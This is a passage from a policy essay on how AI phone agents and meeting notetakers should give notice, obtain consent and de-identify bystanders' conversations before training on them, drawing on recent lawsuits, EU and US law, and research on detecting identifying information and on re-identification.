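A vendor usually has only the first few seconds of a call to tell a bystander anything. It can give notice, which means telling the person what will happen to the conversation, whether or not they can refuse. It can also ask for consent, which is the person's agreement to a stated use, as defined by the relevant law. Several of the disputes below arose because a company gave notice, or left its customer to give it, and then treated the notice as consent.

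### Four facts a caller might hear

A greeting can convey four facts that matter to the caller. In the sample wording, "Northline" is an invented vendor.

| Fact | Sample wording | What the caller can do with it | Where the law makes it matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company records the call | "This call is recorded" | Keep back a card number, or hang up | California's section 632 |
| The speaker is an AI | "I'm an AI assistant" | Speak more plainly, or ask for a person | The EU's AI Act, Maine |
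| Another company receives the call | "run by Northline" | Send that company a request or complaint | California's section 631, the GDPR |
| The conversation may train models | "may use it to train its AI models" | Object before the training happens | The GDPR, section 631 |

A caller who is told only that the call is recorded, that an AI is answering, or that a vendor handles the call can't work out the other facts, including whether the vendor trains on the call. Someone who hears only about a recording will probably assume that the restaurant keeps it. A restaurant could run an AI on its own computers without a vendor, and a vendor could handle every call without training on any.

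The familiar sentence "This call may be recorded for quality and training purposes" doesn't cover the last fact. Companies used it long before AI agents answered phones, when "training" meant that a supervisor might play the recording to coach an employee. People who learned the phrase then have no reason to connect it with software. If the voice has just introduced itself as an AI, an attentive caller might question what "training" means, but most callers are thinking about their order.

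Even people who take consent seriously can fail to mention that conversations may be used for training. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes a study in which an AI interviewed volunteers on an outside company's platform. The researchers told the volunteers that the interviewer was an AI and asked them not to reveal confidential information, but their instructions didn't describe the platform's policies on keeping the conversations and training on them. They recommend that future studies explain these policies to participants.

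### Thompson v. SoundHound

In July 2026 a woman named Thompson sued SoundHound, whose voice agent takes phone orders for several restaurant chains. She alleges that when she called a Chipotle, SoundHound's agent answered, transcribed the call as she spoke, collected her name and credit card details, and kept them to improve SoundHound's models. According to Bleicher and Landis, she emphasizes in her complaint that she was told only that the call "will be recorded", so by her account she heard just one of the four facts.

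SoundHound can answer that she knew of the recording and stayed on the line, and that few people ordering a burrito care which contractor runs the phone. This is a reasonable reply to a complaint about the recording itself, but a weaker one to her main complaint that another company took the conversation for its own purposes.

Thompson also quotes SoundHound's privacy policy, in which the company describes using conversations to improve its services and sharing some information with partners. She offers these statements as evidence that SoundHound is an outsider to the call. An honest description of training on a website that callers never see may therefore help the people suing the vendor without informing callers. The remedy is to put the same information in the greeting rather than make the policy vaguer, which would leave callers no better informed.

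The timing of the greeting matters too. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that calls reach SoundHound's servers before any greeting plays. Some company has to answer a call before a notice can play, and the vendor captures little if the caller is silent until the notice ends, but people often start talking early. A careful vendor would begin transcribing only after the notice ends, or have the restaurant's own phone system play the notice before forwarding the call.

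### Chamberlain v. Granola

Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident, never used the notetaker Granola. She alleges that someone else in her online meetings did, and that it captured her words from that person's computer. Her complaint quotes Granola's marketing: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." According to PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models*, she also alleges that Granola trains on data from its Free and Business plans unless the user switches this off. Chamberlain could not switch it off herself because she had no account.

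Granola offers two notices, an automatic message in the meeting's chat and a watermark on the user's video, but neither is on by default, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). The firm thinks this puts Granola in a worse position than Otter, whose notetaker at least appears in the meeting, where people can object to it or leave. Granola had not yet responded in court to the allegations when the firm wrote in August.

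Granola's advice to its users is much better than its default settings. In its guide to meeting consent, Granola recommends telling people in the invitation, asking a yes-or-no question before the discussion starts, and switching to handwritten notes if anyone refuses. It also warns that a vague "this call may be recorded" may not be enough, a point close to Thompson's complaint against SoundHound. Granola acknowledges that the chat message and watermark "give notice, not agreement". Granola's *Changelog* shows that since February 2025 the app has also displayed a reminder to request consent.

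But none of the guide's three sample scripts mentions training. In the script for client meetings, the user explains that the software transcribes the audio and then deletes it, and asks whether the client is comfortable proceeding. The transcript remains, though, and Granola's *Models & training* states that the company may by default use anonymized data to improve its services. Even if the user follows the script word for word, a client who says yes has agreed only to the transcription, not to the use of her data for training.

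Leaving users to get consent also means that it depends on whether they remember to ask and are polite enough to do so. ZwillGen concludes from the Otter lawsuit that a vendor should either get consent itself or build the product so that nobody can use it without getting consent. Google's *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026) announces something close to this, a setting that stops note-taking, recording, and transcription from starting in a Google Meet call until participants on supported devices actively agree. The setting is off by default, so an organization's administrator has to turn it on.

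### What the law accepts as consent

In American law, staying on the line often counts as consent to being recorded. In Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney (2006), Californians sued a brokerage whose Atlanta office had secretly recorded their calls. The California Supreme Court explained that a business can avoid breaking the state's recording law by announcing the recording at the start of the call, because anyone who objects can decline to continue. This is implied consent, which a court infers from the caller's decision to stay on the line after hearing the announcement.

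The leading recent decision on how far that agreement extends is *Calhoun v. Google, LLC* (2024), written by Judge Milan Smith for the federal appeals court for the western states. Google had told Chrome users that the personal information the browser stores wouldn't go to Google unless they turned on sync, which copies browsing data to a Google account. People who had left sync off sued over data that Google collected anyway. In its defense, Google cited its general privacy policy, which described the collection and which those users had accepted.

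The trial judge held a seven-and-a-half-hour hearing, with expert witnesses, on whether Google collected the same data from people using other browsers. She found that it did, concluded that the general policy therefore applied, and ruled for Google. The appeals court reversed the ruling because ordinary users know nothing about that technical distinction. It said she should have asked what a reasonable user would have understood from all of Google's statements together.

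Under Smith, the company has to prove consent. Consent can be implied, but it must be actual, and it covers only "the particular conduct" the person agreed to or "substantially the same conduct". A disclosure doesn't establish consent if a reasonable user could plausibly have read it as not revealing the practice. The court expects a reasonable user to have the sophistication of the general public, not a business lawyer's skill at finding clauses.

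Under this standard, the quality-and-training sentence probably doesn't get consent to train a model, because a reasonable caller could plausibly take it to mean staff training, whether or not most callers would. The words Thompson heard are even weaker, since they don't mention training at all.

Calhoun has limits as a precedent for bystanders. The court sent the question of consent back for trial, so it didn't decide that the users had refused. Its reading of California law also doesn't bind the state court hearing Thompson's case. On the other hand, the Chrome users had at least accepted Google's policy, while a caller has usually accepted nothing. That is why the plaintiffs in Ambriz reject consent through the policies of the companies they phoned. Calhoun gives a vendor another reason to read each restaurant's privacy policy, since a contrary promise there may outweigh a clear statement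 in the vendor's own.

The GDPR has stricter requirements. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Silence and inactivity don't count, so a caller doesn't consent to training by staying on the line. "Specific" means that the vendor should ask about training separately from recording. Consent may not be freely given if the restaurant won't take an order from someone who refuses. Withdrawal is harder to honor, since a vendor can stop using a recording more easily than it can remove the recording's effect on a finished model.

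A vendor that relies on legitimate interests rather than consent under the GDPR still has to inform callers and respect objections. Its greeting might therefore be identical to one used in California but serve a different legal purpose. A greeting isn't enough for voiceprints in Illinois, where the law requires a written release.

### The duty to admit to being an AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply conversational AI systems to design them so that people know they are talking to an AI. The duty usually falls on the vendor, so a restaurant using the system can't avoid it by choosing a more human-sounding greeting. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. In June the EU postponed much of the rest of the act, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains that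 this duty kept its original date.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a phone agent should say explicitly at the start of a call that it is an AI, for example with "This is an AI-powered assistant". The word "assistant" alone is too ambiguous, and neither a tone or chime nor a sentence in the terms and conditions is enough by itself. An agent that handles complaints or gives health or financial advice will probably need to repeat the reminder during a long call. It must also say what it is when somebody asks.

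There is an exception when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits it to cases where there is almost no doubt. An AI with a natural-sounding voice on a public phone line won't qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their formal adoption until all the translations were ready. But Article 50 itself has applied since August.

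An agent that makes bookings must also disclose whom it is acting for. If it phones a hairdresser, it should tell them that it is an AI calling for a particular customer. This duty doesn't require it to add that the vendor keeps the recording or trains on it. The Commission says that the AI disclosure serves a different purpose from the information that data protection law requires and doesn't affect that requirement.

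Article 50(1) also doesn't cover some of the AI that bystanders are least likely to notice. The guidelines exclude transcription tools, which don't converse with anyone, and software that helps a human employee talk to customers. So the duty probably wouldn't cover Granola's transcription, or the part of Misael Ambriz's call in which Google's software allegedly suggested replies to a Verizon employee. The GDPR's duty to inform people still applies in such cases. If software reads emotions from a caller's voice, a separate part of Article 50 requires the deployer to tell the caller.

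American rules vary by state. Since September 2025, Maine has required businesses to disclose the use of AI in a voice or text conversation if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think they were dealing with a human, with penalties of up to $1,000, according to CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*. California is stricter about calls that a business places with an artificial voice. A live person must announce the artificial voice, explain the call and get consent before it plays, according to Mondaq's *AI Telemarketing Calls*. Few laws require a company to get consent before an automated system speaks, and doing so would defeat much of the purpose of automating the call.

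### What people notice, understand and choose

Direct evidence about phone greetings is scarce, so most of what researchers know comes from voice assistants and wearable cameras.

Amazon's Alexa used to send users to a phone app to approve an outside developer's request for their data, but it now lets them agree aloud during a conversation. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) accepts that this is more convenient but argues that asking "on the fly" undermines informed consent. It adds that speech makes it harder to tell the outside developer from the company that runs the platform. An agent that takes a restaurant's phone orders has the same problem, because one voice speaks for both the restaurant and the agent's vendor.

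A follow-up paper, *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023), reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and discuss their reasons. Experts from universities, industry and the public sector rated possible requirements for spoken consent on how relevant they were, whether platforms could act on them, and whether people could use them. The main themes included asking for fewer decisions and treating a permission according to the person's ability to opt out. The study gathered informed opinion about good design and didn't measure what users understood.

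Research on smart glasses is closer to the bystander's position, because the person in front of the camera hasn't agreed to anything, but it offers little evidence about what bystanders notice. One study reviewed in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) drew on 17 focus-group participants and 11 privacy experts to propose consent mechanisms, but didn't compare them in everyday use. Another ran a short technical test with 12 people and showed videos to 150 others to see whether they found the device acceptable. A third collected wearers' accounts of how bystanders reacted, which, according to the review, don't directly measure how many bystanders detected the device.

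*Mind the Gap* (2026) considers a ring of lights around the camera that turns white for video, green for AI and orange for livestreaming. People who know the color code could tell these uses apart, which they couldn't do with a single recording light. A good spoken greeting could make the same distinctions without requiring people to learn a code.

Surveys show that people want companies to ask for their consent. Chamberlain's complaint cites a Consumer Reports finding that 92% of Americans think internet companies should need consent before selling or sharing personal data, and a Pew finding that about 81% are concerned about how companies use the data they collect. Such answers are easy to give, though, because people don't have to give anything up to agree with a survey question.

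People's choices when asked are better evidence. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. PPC Land reports that the complaint cites an industry analysis in which 85% of users worldwide and 94% of those in the United States declined. Before the prompt, companies could treat the same people's silence as acceptance. If phone calls are similar, the fact that a caller stays on the line is very poor evidence that they would agree to have the call used for training.

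The comparison isn't perfect, because people may dislike advertising more than they dislike helping a pizza line understand accents. A vendor could find out fairly cheaply. It could play two greetings at random and then ask 400 callers in each group whether another company received the call and whether that company might train on it. For one group, the margin of error would be at most about 5 percentage points:

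$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{400}}\approx 0.049$$

It would be about 7 points for the difference between the two groups. Such results would be useful evidence of what a reasonable caller understands, but they would help the plaintiffs if most callers answered incorrectly.

### When a notice is enough

A clear notice seems enough for many calls. A caller who orders a pizza reveals little, has heard recording announcements for years, and can phone somebody else. Asking every caller about AI training would irritate people who don't care, and the experts in Seymour and colleagues' study wanted fewer consent decisions. In online meetings, joining after a clear announcement is an established way to consent. *Jarvis* (2026), which presents an AI participant for Zoom discussions, follows this norm: "disclosing the agent and joining the meeting is how a participant consents". The agent appears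 under its own name in the list of participants, so nobody overlooks it or mistakes it for a person.

This argument depends on the caller being able to leave. An announcement informs people who can't realistically leave, but it doesn't give them a choice. Someone whose bank card has just been stolen can't call another bank's fraud line instead. A tenant whose town has only one power company can't switch to another, and a patient who needs a prescription before the pharmacy closes has no time to go elsewhere. An employee who sees a notetaker in a meeting with her boss is free to leave, but few people in her position would.

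The notice also has to describe uses that the company may not have planned yet, as the history of Intercom's "improve" clause shows. A caller can't consent to a use that nobody can describe, so the vendor should promise to use the conversations only for the purpose it names.

Some bystanders never hear the notice, such as a child talking in the background or someone who takes over the phone halfway through an order. The caller's consent doesn't cover them.

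A notice with an easy way to refuse is fair for routine orders if the greeting includes all four facts. On a line that people can't reasonably avoid, or one where they discuss their health or money troubles, the vendor should ask callers for explicit consent or leave the calls out of training. A vendor that follows this rule will lose some of the more interesting conversations, because people who can't easily hang up often have the most to reveal.

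### Five ways to offer a choice

| Design | If the caller says nothing | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | The vendor may train | Quick, and keeps nearly every call | The only way to refuse is to hang up |
| Keypress or spoken opt-out | The vendor may train | The caller can refuse and still order | Many callers won't notice or bother |
| Separate opt-in | The vendor doesn't train | Strongest evidence of agreement | Loses most calls if people respond as they did to Apple |
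| Request after the call | The vendor doesn't train | The caller knows what she said and is no longer in a hurry | Comes too late to authorize the capture |
| No training without an account | The vendor doesn't train | The person has terms to read and a setting to change | Excludes ordinary callers |

An opt-out works only if the software enforces it. When a caller presses 9 to opt out, the phone system has to mark the call, and the mark has to carry over from the recording to the transcript, the summary and any copy that goes to a human reviewer. The vendor's training software then has to skip every marked item. If the caller objects in words ("I don't want you using this"), the agent should treat that as a refusal even though it isn't the official phrase. An auditor can check the opt-out by pressing 9 on a test call and looking for that call in the next training set.

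People should also lose nothing by refusing. If the agent transfers anyone who refuses to a 20-minute queue for a human, the callers who stay silent haven't agreed very freely, because refusing would have meant a long wait.

Vendors would lose a lot of data if they asked for a separate opt-in, but perhaps less than they fear. If callers responded like the iPhone users, between 6% and 15% would agree. That would leave 6,000 to 15,000 calls out of 100,000, which may be enough for fine-tuning. The callers who agree may speak differently from those who don't, which could affect what the model learns.

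If the restaurant asks for consent after the call, the caller can decide knowing whether she mentioned her illness or her divorce. The restaurant could send a text message with the receipt saying, "Northline would like to use your call to train its AI. Reply YES to allow this." Under the GDPR, consent has to come before the training, so this timing can work if the restaurant already has a valid basis for the recording. In California, later consent can't make an unlawful interception lawful, so the greeting must still tell callers about the recording and the vendor's presence.

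Restricting training to account holders is the simplest rule, but it loses the most data because it removes bystanders' calls from the training set altogether. It also relies on account holders having a real choice. They have a setting, but its default can change, as Wheeler found with Claude. In a meeting, one person's account doesn't show what the other people want. MoFo suggests letting any participant pause or remove the notetaker, which gives people without accounts some control over what it records, though not over what the vendor has already stored.

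### Rewriting a greeting

Vendors can object that nobody will listen to a long legal notice before ordering dinner. The following versions of the notice test this objection, assuming a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second. Each version's word count includes its opening, "Thanks for calling Rosa's Pizza", and its closing, "What can I get you?"

| Step | Middle of the greeting | Words | Seconds |
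|---|---|---|---|
| Poor version | "This call may be recorded for quality and training purposes." | 20 | 8.0 |
| Identify the AI | "I'm an AI assistant, and this call is recorded." | 19 | 7.6 |
| Name the vendor | "I'm an AI assistant run by Northline, which records this call." | 21 | 8.4 |
| Disclose the training | "I'm an AI assistant run by Northline, which records this call and may use it to train its AI models." | 30 | 12.0 |
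| Add a way to refuse | The same, then "Press 9 anytime to keep your call out of training." | 40 | 16.0 |

The stock phrase is so wordy that replacing it leaves enough room for the AI disclosure and nearly enough for the vendor's name as well. The complete greeting is eight seconds longer than the poor one. Over 100,000 calls, that adds up to about 222 hours of callers' time, which matters even though each caller loses little.

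For a clinic or a bank, the vendor could stop after the third version and ask, "May Northline use this call to train its AI models? Say yes or no; I'll help you either way." This greeting also has 40 words, so asking permission adds only the time the caller takes to answer, compared with explaining the opt-out. The agent should treat silence, "what?" and "I just want my prescription" as no.

A sixteen-second greeting is too short to tell callers everything the GDPR requires, such as how long the vendor keeps the recording, the legal basis and how to complain. The restaurant can put those details on its website and text a link to callers who want them. The greeting should still include anything that would surprise people, because callers who don't know that Northline exists won't look for its privacy policy.

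Many agents let callers talk over the greeting, and regular customers will do so. Someone who says "two large pepperonis" after four seconds will never hear the sentence about training. The software can record how much of the greeting it had played when the caller began to speak. If the caller cut in before that sentence, the vendor can play it at the end of the order or leave the call out of the training set.

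## Choosing conversations and removing identities

Once a vendor knows which callers heard an adequate notice and didn't refuse, it can start building a training set. It first drops whole categories of conversation, then cuts the rest down to what it needs for training and removes duplicates. After that, it replaces the details that identify people and has someone check a sample. Each step exposes the conversations to more software and staff, so the vendor should remove the most private ones first.

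### Conversations to leave out

| Conversation | How the vendor can spot it | What the agent may fail to learn |
|---|---|---|
| The caller refused or missed the notice | The opt-out mark and the greeting log | How regular customers talk, since they often interrupt the greeting |
| A child is speaking | Mentions of age, school or asking a parent | How to understand young voices |
| Health | The type of business, plus a list of conditions and medicines | How to handle allergies |
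| Payment | The agent's request for a card number | How to take card details |
| Emergencies | Transfers to emergency services, phrases such as "gas leak" | When to drop the script and get help |

Dropping a whole health call is safer than deleting its sensitive words. If a caller asks which wigs suit someone having chemotherapy, the illness is still fairly clear after "chemotherapy" is deleted. Payment details are easier to isolate because the caller can type the card number on the keypad while the recording pauses.

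Keyword filters will miss some calls, such as one from a ten-year-old who places an order without mentioning her age. Excluding every clinic's phone line is more reliable than searching all lines for sick people. Fin, for example, excludes businesses with health privacy agreements.

These exclusions can make the agent worse at the calls where mistakes are most dangerous. An ordering agent that never trains on calls about allergies could hurt someone, so the vendor's staff should write practice calls to replace the excluded ones.

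### Trimming and removing duplicates

Training a model to match requests with procedures requires the request and the right procedure, but not the delivery address. The vendor can often cut everything after the customer confirms the order, along with the phone number and the exact time of the call. Anyone with the restaurant's order records could use even the time to identify the customer.

A customer who orders the same pizza by phone every Friday adds about 50 nearly identical calls a year to the training data. The model learns little from the repeated calls and becomes more likely to memorize the customer's address. The vendor should look for such duplicates before removing phone numbers, because the numbers show which calls came from the same person. It can then limit how many calls it keeps from each caller.

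### How software finds identifiers

Fin named Microsoft Presidio among the tools it uses to remove identifying information when it announced its in-house training in 2025. Presidio is a free toolkit that searches for patterns to find details with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers. It finds names and places with a named-entity model, a neural network that has learned from labeled text which words refer to people, places and so on.

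A newer method is to ask a large language model to list every identifying detail in a message. The model can use context to distinguish Paris the person from Paris the city. This method costs more to run, and if another company hosts the model, the vendor has to send that company the transcripts with the identifying details still in them.

Identifying details are harder to remove from transcribed speech. A caller's number may appear as "five five five, oh one four two", and a pattern that looks for digits won't match it. *Auto Review* (2025), which describes a system for extracting information from phone calls, gives examples of "Sabrina" transcribed as "Rina" and of long numbers that lose or gain a digit. A pattern for 16-digit card numbers can miss one transcribed with 15 digits.

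Vendors can make up for some of this by searching for details they already have. For its collection of recorded conversations, *CASPER* (2025) searched each transcript for the names and other details participants had supplied, and silenced them in the audio. An ordering agent's vendor could search for the name, number and address on the order in the same way, though this won't find a neighbor the caller mentions.

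The vendor then has to replace each detail. *DACP* (2025), which trains models to summarize phone conversations, uses both numbered placeholders and invented names. Placeholders are easy to check, but a model trained only on them gets no examples of how people give their names. Invented names read naturally and also help to hide any real names the vendor missed, because a reader can't easily pick them out among thousands of fake ones.

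Audio needs extra care. *RedactOR* (2025), a system for medical recordings, mutes each identifier with a safety margin of 300 milliseconds. It also looks for speech with no words in the transcript, since it could contain a name.

### How often detection fails

Recall is the share of real identifiers that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real identifiers. A detector with low recall leaves people's identifiers in the data, and one with low precision deletes useful text.

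Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, tested Presidio and several language models on 1,000 online tutoring sessions. The tutoring platform had already run its own version of Presidio, which missed 159 names. A lowercase letter could be enough to cause a miss. In examples modeled on the failures, Presidio catches "hey Olivia" but misses "hey olivia". This matters for phone calls because raw speech transcripts often lack capital letters, as *Call2Instruct* (2026) notes in describing a way to turn call center recordings into training data.

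Presidio also flagged thousands of harmless numbers, including 3,386 that it mistook for dates. Phone orders contain many numbers, so a careless setup could delete the quantities and prices the agent most needs to learn.

*REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, separates identifiers by how sensitive they are. Presidio detected only 7% of the most sensitive identifiers and 2% of those that people gave in part.

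| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring chats (Zhou and colleagues) | Presidio | 25% | 75% |
| The same | Gemini 3 Pro, told which passages were math | 89% | 76% |
| The same | Claude 4.5 Opus, told the same | 93% | 73% |
| Most sensitive details (*REDACT*) | Presidio | – | 7% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | – | 74% |
| The same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 77% |

The tutoring figures are approximate because the researchers never saw the original names. They had a language model fill the gaps with plausible names and checked a sample of the results. Newer models may well do better than those in the table.

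For speech, the best evidence comes from Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026), in *DialogPII*. They trained detectors of personal information on invented dialogues in 11 languages and measured F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. The average fell from 89 on written dialogues to 86 when they converted the dialogues to speech and transcribed them. On ten real phone calls between friends and relatives, the detector for transcripts scored 84, counting any detection as correct even if it had the wrong label. Detection was also weaker in Arabic and Hindi than in English, so a vendor that reports one average may be protecting some callers much less than others.

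Published results can make a detector look better than it is. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that no identifiers leaked in 1,124 queries, but the test used the paper's own dataset. A detector can also raise its recall by flagging almost everything. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) avoids this problem by setting every detector to the same false-alarm rate, 0.1% on real chatbot conversations, before comparing recall. A vendor choosing a detector should compare the options the same way on its own transcripts.

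### What 98% recall leaves behind

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a vendor collects 2,000,000 conversations a week, and 10% of them contain three identifiers each. If its software finds 98% of identifiers and the misses are independent, the chance that one of these 200,000 conversations keeps at least one identifier is:

$$1-0.98^3\approx 0.059$$

That comes to about 11,800 conversations a week. Most measured recall rates are well below 98%, and the total rises quickly as recall falls.

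| Recall per identifier | Conversations a week that keep at least one |
|---|---|
| 98% | 11,800 |
| 90% | 54,200 |
| 75% | 115,600 |

Misses probably aren't independent, because a bad phone line can garble the name, the street and the number in the same call. At 98% recall, the software misses 12,000 identifiers a week. If it always missed three in the same conversation, only 4,000 conversations would contain missed identifiers, but each would reveal much more.

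A check by hand needs a large sample. In a random sample of 500 from the full two million, a reviewer would find about three conversations with a missed identifier, and there is a 5% chance of finding none. As a rule of thumb, if a reviewer finds no misses in *n* conversations, the vendor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 2,000 conversations a week contain a missed identifier, a reviewer would have to check 3,000 and find no misses, assuming that the reviewer never overlooks one. The vendor should also draw separate samples for each language and for poor phone lines, where misses are likely to be more common.

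### Recognizable without a name

People can still be recognizable even if every name and number is detected. Suppose a caller says she is the only vet on the island and needs a cake for her twins on Saturday. Each detail is ordinary, but together they identify her. Her neighbors would recognize her, and a stranger could find her with a web search.

Language models have made such searches cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used interviews that Anthropic's AI had conducted with scientists and that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. They picked 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and gave a profile of each to an AI agent with web access. They judged that the agent correctly identified nine. It cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

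Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to identify the participants in all 1,250 interviews in the collection, including those with people in other jobs, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of participants, so the true number could be higher. To measure the success rate properly, the researchers generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best models named the right person in almost half of them. Without searching the web, some models identified 15% to 28% of them from what they had learned in training.

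Names and other entities were then masked in a sample of the interviews where models had identified the interviewee. At least one model still identified the interviewee in 85% of that sample. These people had all advertised themselves online, so an ordinary caller would be harder to identify.

Removing the business's name may not hide its identity either. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), GPT-4o-mini could name the company in 67% of earnings calls after a named-entity tool had masked the transcripts. More thorough cleaning by a language model cut this to 9%. Large public companies are easier to guess than a neighborhood restaurant, but a trademarked burger would identify a chain just as easily.

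### Voices and turns of phrase

Training on audio raises another problem, because a voice can identify a speaker who says nothing personal. Software can replace the voice with an artificial one, but *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) reports that some systems looked strong only because the attacks against them were weak, and that better attacks identified speakers much more often. Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2025) tested leading systems for the US standards institute NIST in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, and found that all of them leaked some information about identity. An attacker did only slightly better than chance against the best system, but with the worst, the right speaker was among the top 50 candidates 45% of the time.

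Anonymization that works well on average can still leave a few people easy to recognize, as *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) points out.

Training only on transcripts leaves out the speaker's voice, but vocabulary and phrasing can also identify people. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) disguised the voices in recorded phone conversations well enough to defeat software that compares voices. A program that compared vocabulary and phrasing could still match speakers, and it improved as it saw more of their speech. When a language model paraphrased the transcripts, this program did roughly no better than chance. But paraphrasing also tends to remove the hesitations and odd wording that make real calls worth training on. Identifying someone by their wording also requires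 another sample of their speech, so the risk is greater for a frequent caller than for someone who phones once.

### The case that the remaining risk is small

Vendors can argue that these studies show careful cleaning works. Researchers found no verified match for more than 96% of Anthropic's interviews, even though the participants had talked at length about their work. Most people who phone to order a pizza reveal far less. The interviews were also public, whereas an outsider would have to break into a vendor's systems to get its training set.

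*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this view. Li, Wen and Li took 53 of the same interviews that they had already re-identified and cleaned them in several ways. After cleaning with Presidio, AI agents still identified between 26 and 40 of the speakers, depending on the agent. Li, Wen and Li's own method cut this to between 0 and 7. It uses a model with web search to list the clues that could identify a speaker, then has a model rewrite the passages containing them until it can no longer infer the sensitive details. The method produces several versions and chooses among them by how much they reveal and how much useful content they keep.

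With this protection, the rewritten interviews kept only about three quarters of the information the researchers wanted to preserve. That loss might be acceptable for a food order, where the agent needs the request but not the caller's personal history.

The vendors' case is convincing for short orders if the vendor rewrites unusual details as well as names. It is much weaker for a 20-minute call about a disputed insurance claim, which is more like an interview than an order. It also depends on how well the vendor removes identities. Doyle writes that Intercom removes both direct and indirect identifiers, and that an outside company tests Fin every quarter for problems including leaks of personal data. Jackson reports that Otter calls its recordings "de-identified" but doesn't explain how it de-identifies them. A vendor that relies on this argument should publish its recall on its own transcripts.

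### When regulators accept data as anonymous

*Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as "legal rather than technical", because the law regulates data that identifies people. In July 2026 the EU's data protection regulators published *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026), a draft test of when data is anonymous enough to fall outside the GDPR. The consultation on the draft ran until October 30 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

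The draft sets three criteria, and data that meets all of them counts as anonymous:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of details in the dataset belongs to only one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record with information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the dataset to learn something about a particular person that they couldn't have worked out from general knowledge.

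Most conversations would fail the first criterion, because hardly any two are alike. A phone order would probably fail the second as well, since the restaurant has its own record of it. Conversations that fail may still count as anonymous, but the company must then show that the chance of anyone being identified is "insignificant" in practice.

The chance of identification has to be insignificant for everyone in the dataset. If some people remain identifiable and the company doesn't separate their records from the others, it must treat the whole dataset as personal data. A training set with 11,800 missed names and numbers would clearly fail this test. The EDPB also warns against relying on a lack of motive to identify people, and says that contractual promises can only supplement technical protection. It expects AI agents to make identification even easier.

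Whether cleaned transcripts count as anonymous can depend on who holds them. An independent company that receives them may be unable to identify anyone, while a vendor that still has the original recordings can do so by comparing the two. If the vendor is only a processor, the EDPB judges the data from the perspective of the business it works for. Intercom says it trains as the shops' processor, and a shop that keeps its chat logs could probably recognize its customers in the training data. Intercom promises to keep applying the GDPR to that data, and may therefore be legally required to do so.

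The vendor also needs a legal basis for cleaning the conversations, because cleaning them involves processing personal data. If it relies on legitimate interests as that basis, deleting the originals immediately afterwards counts in its favor. It shouldn't describe the data as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

American rules can be easier to satisfy than the EU's. Transcripts that count as de-identified under HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers could still be personal data in the EU. This is unlikely to change soon, since White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's national governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data.

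### Substitutes for real conversations

A vendor can avoid some of these problems by training on something else.

| Substitute | Main loss | Remaining privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations rewritten from real ones | Hesitations, odd phrasing and transcription errors | A distinctive story may survive the rewriting |
| Conversations invented by a model | Variety, and difficulties nobody thought of | Very low |
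| Aggregate statistics | The conversations themselves | Low, except for small groups |
| Recordings of paid volunteers | Real needs and real outcomes | The volunteers' own voices and details |

*CompanionBench* (2026), a test for AI companions, has 500 examples, 417 of them rewritten from real conversations. It replaced relatives' names with roles, such as "the user's mother", and exact dates with phrases such as "three days ago". A language model then rewrote each conversation, and people reviewed the results. Rewriting preserves what the person wanted and how they felt, but the vendor still has to collect and read the real conversation first, so it needs the same permission as before.

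Fully invented conversations avoid that, but they tend to be repetitive. Roller and colleagues rewrote their prompts to add variety, but reviewers of the generated dialogues still complained of recurring names, hospitals and plots.

Statistics can show where a model fails, though they can't teach it how to reply. They are usually safe if the groups are large, but small groups can reveal information about one person. In an EDPB example, one report shows that six engineers earn €550,000 in total and a second shows that five of them together earn €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000.

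Paid volunteers can agree to clear terms and withdraw later. But a volunteer pretending to be locked out of her bank account knows she can still pay her rent, so she may be calmer and clearer than a real caller.

These methods work better together. A vendor could count its agent's errors by type of request, then pay volunteers to act out the requests it most often gets wrong. When the vendor has to show that it needs real calls, it could compare them with this stronger alternative.

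## Limiting memorization and testing for it

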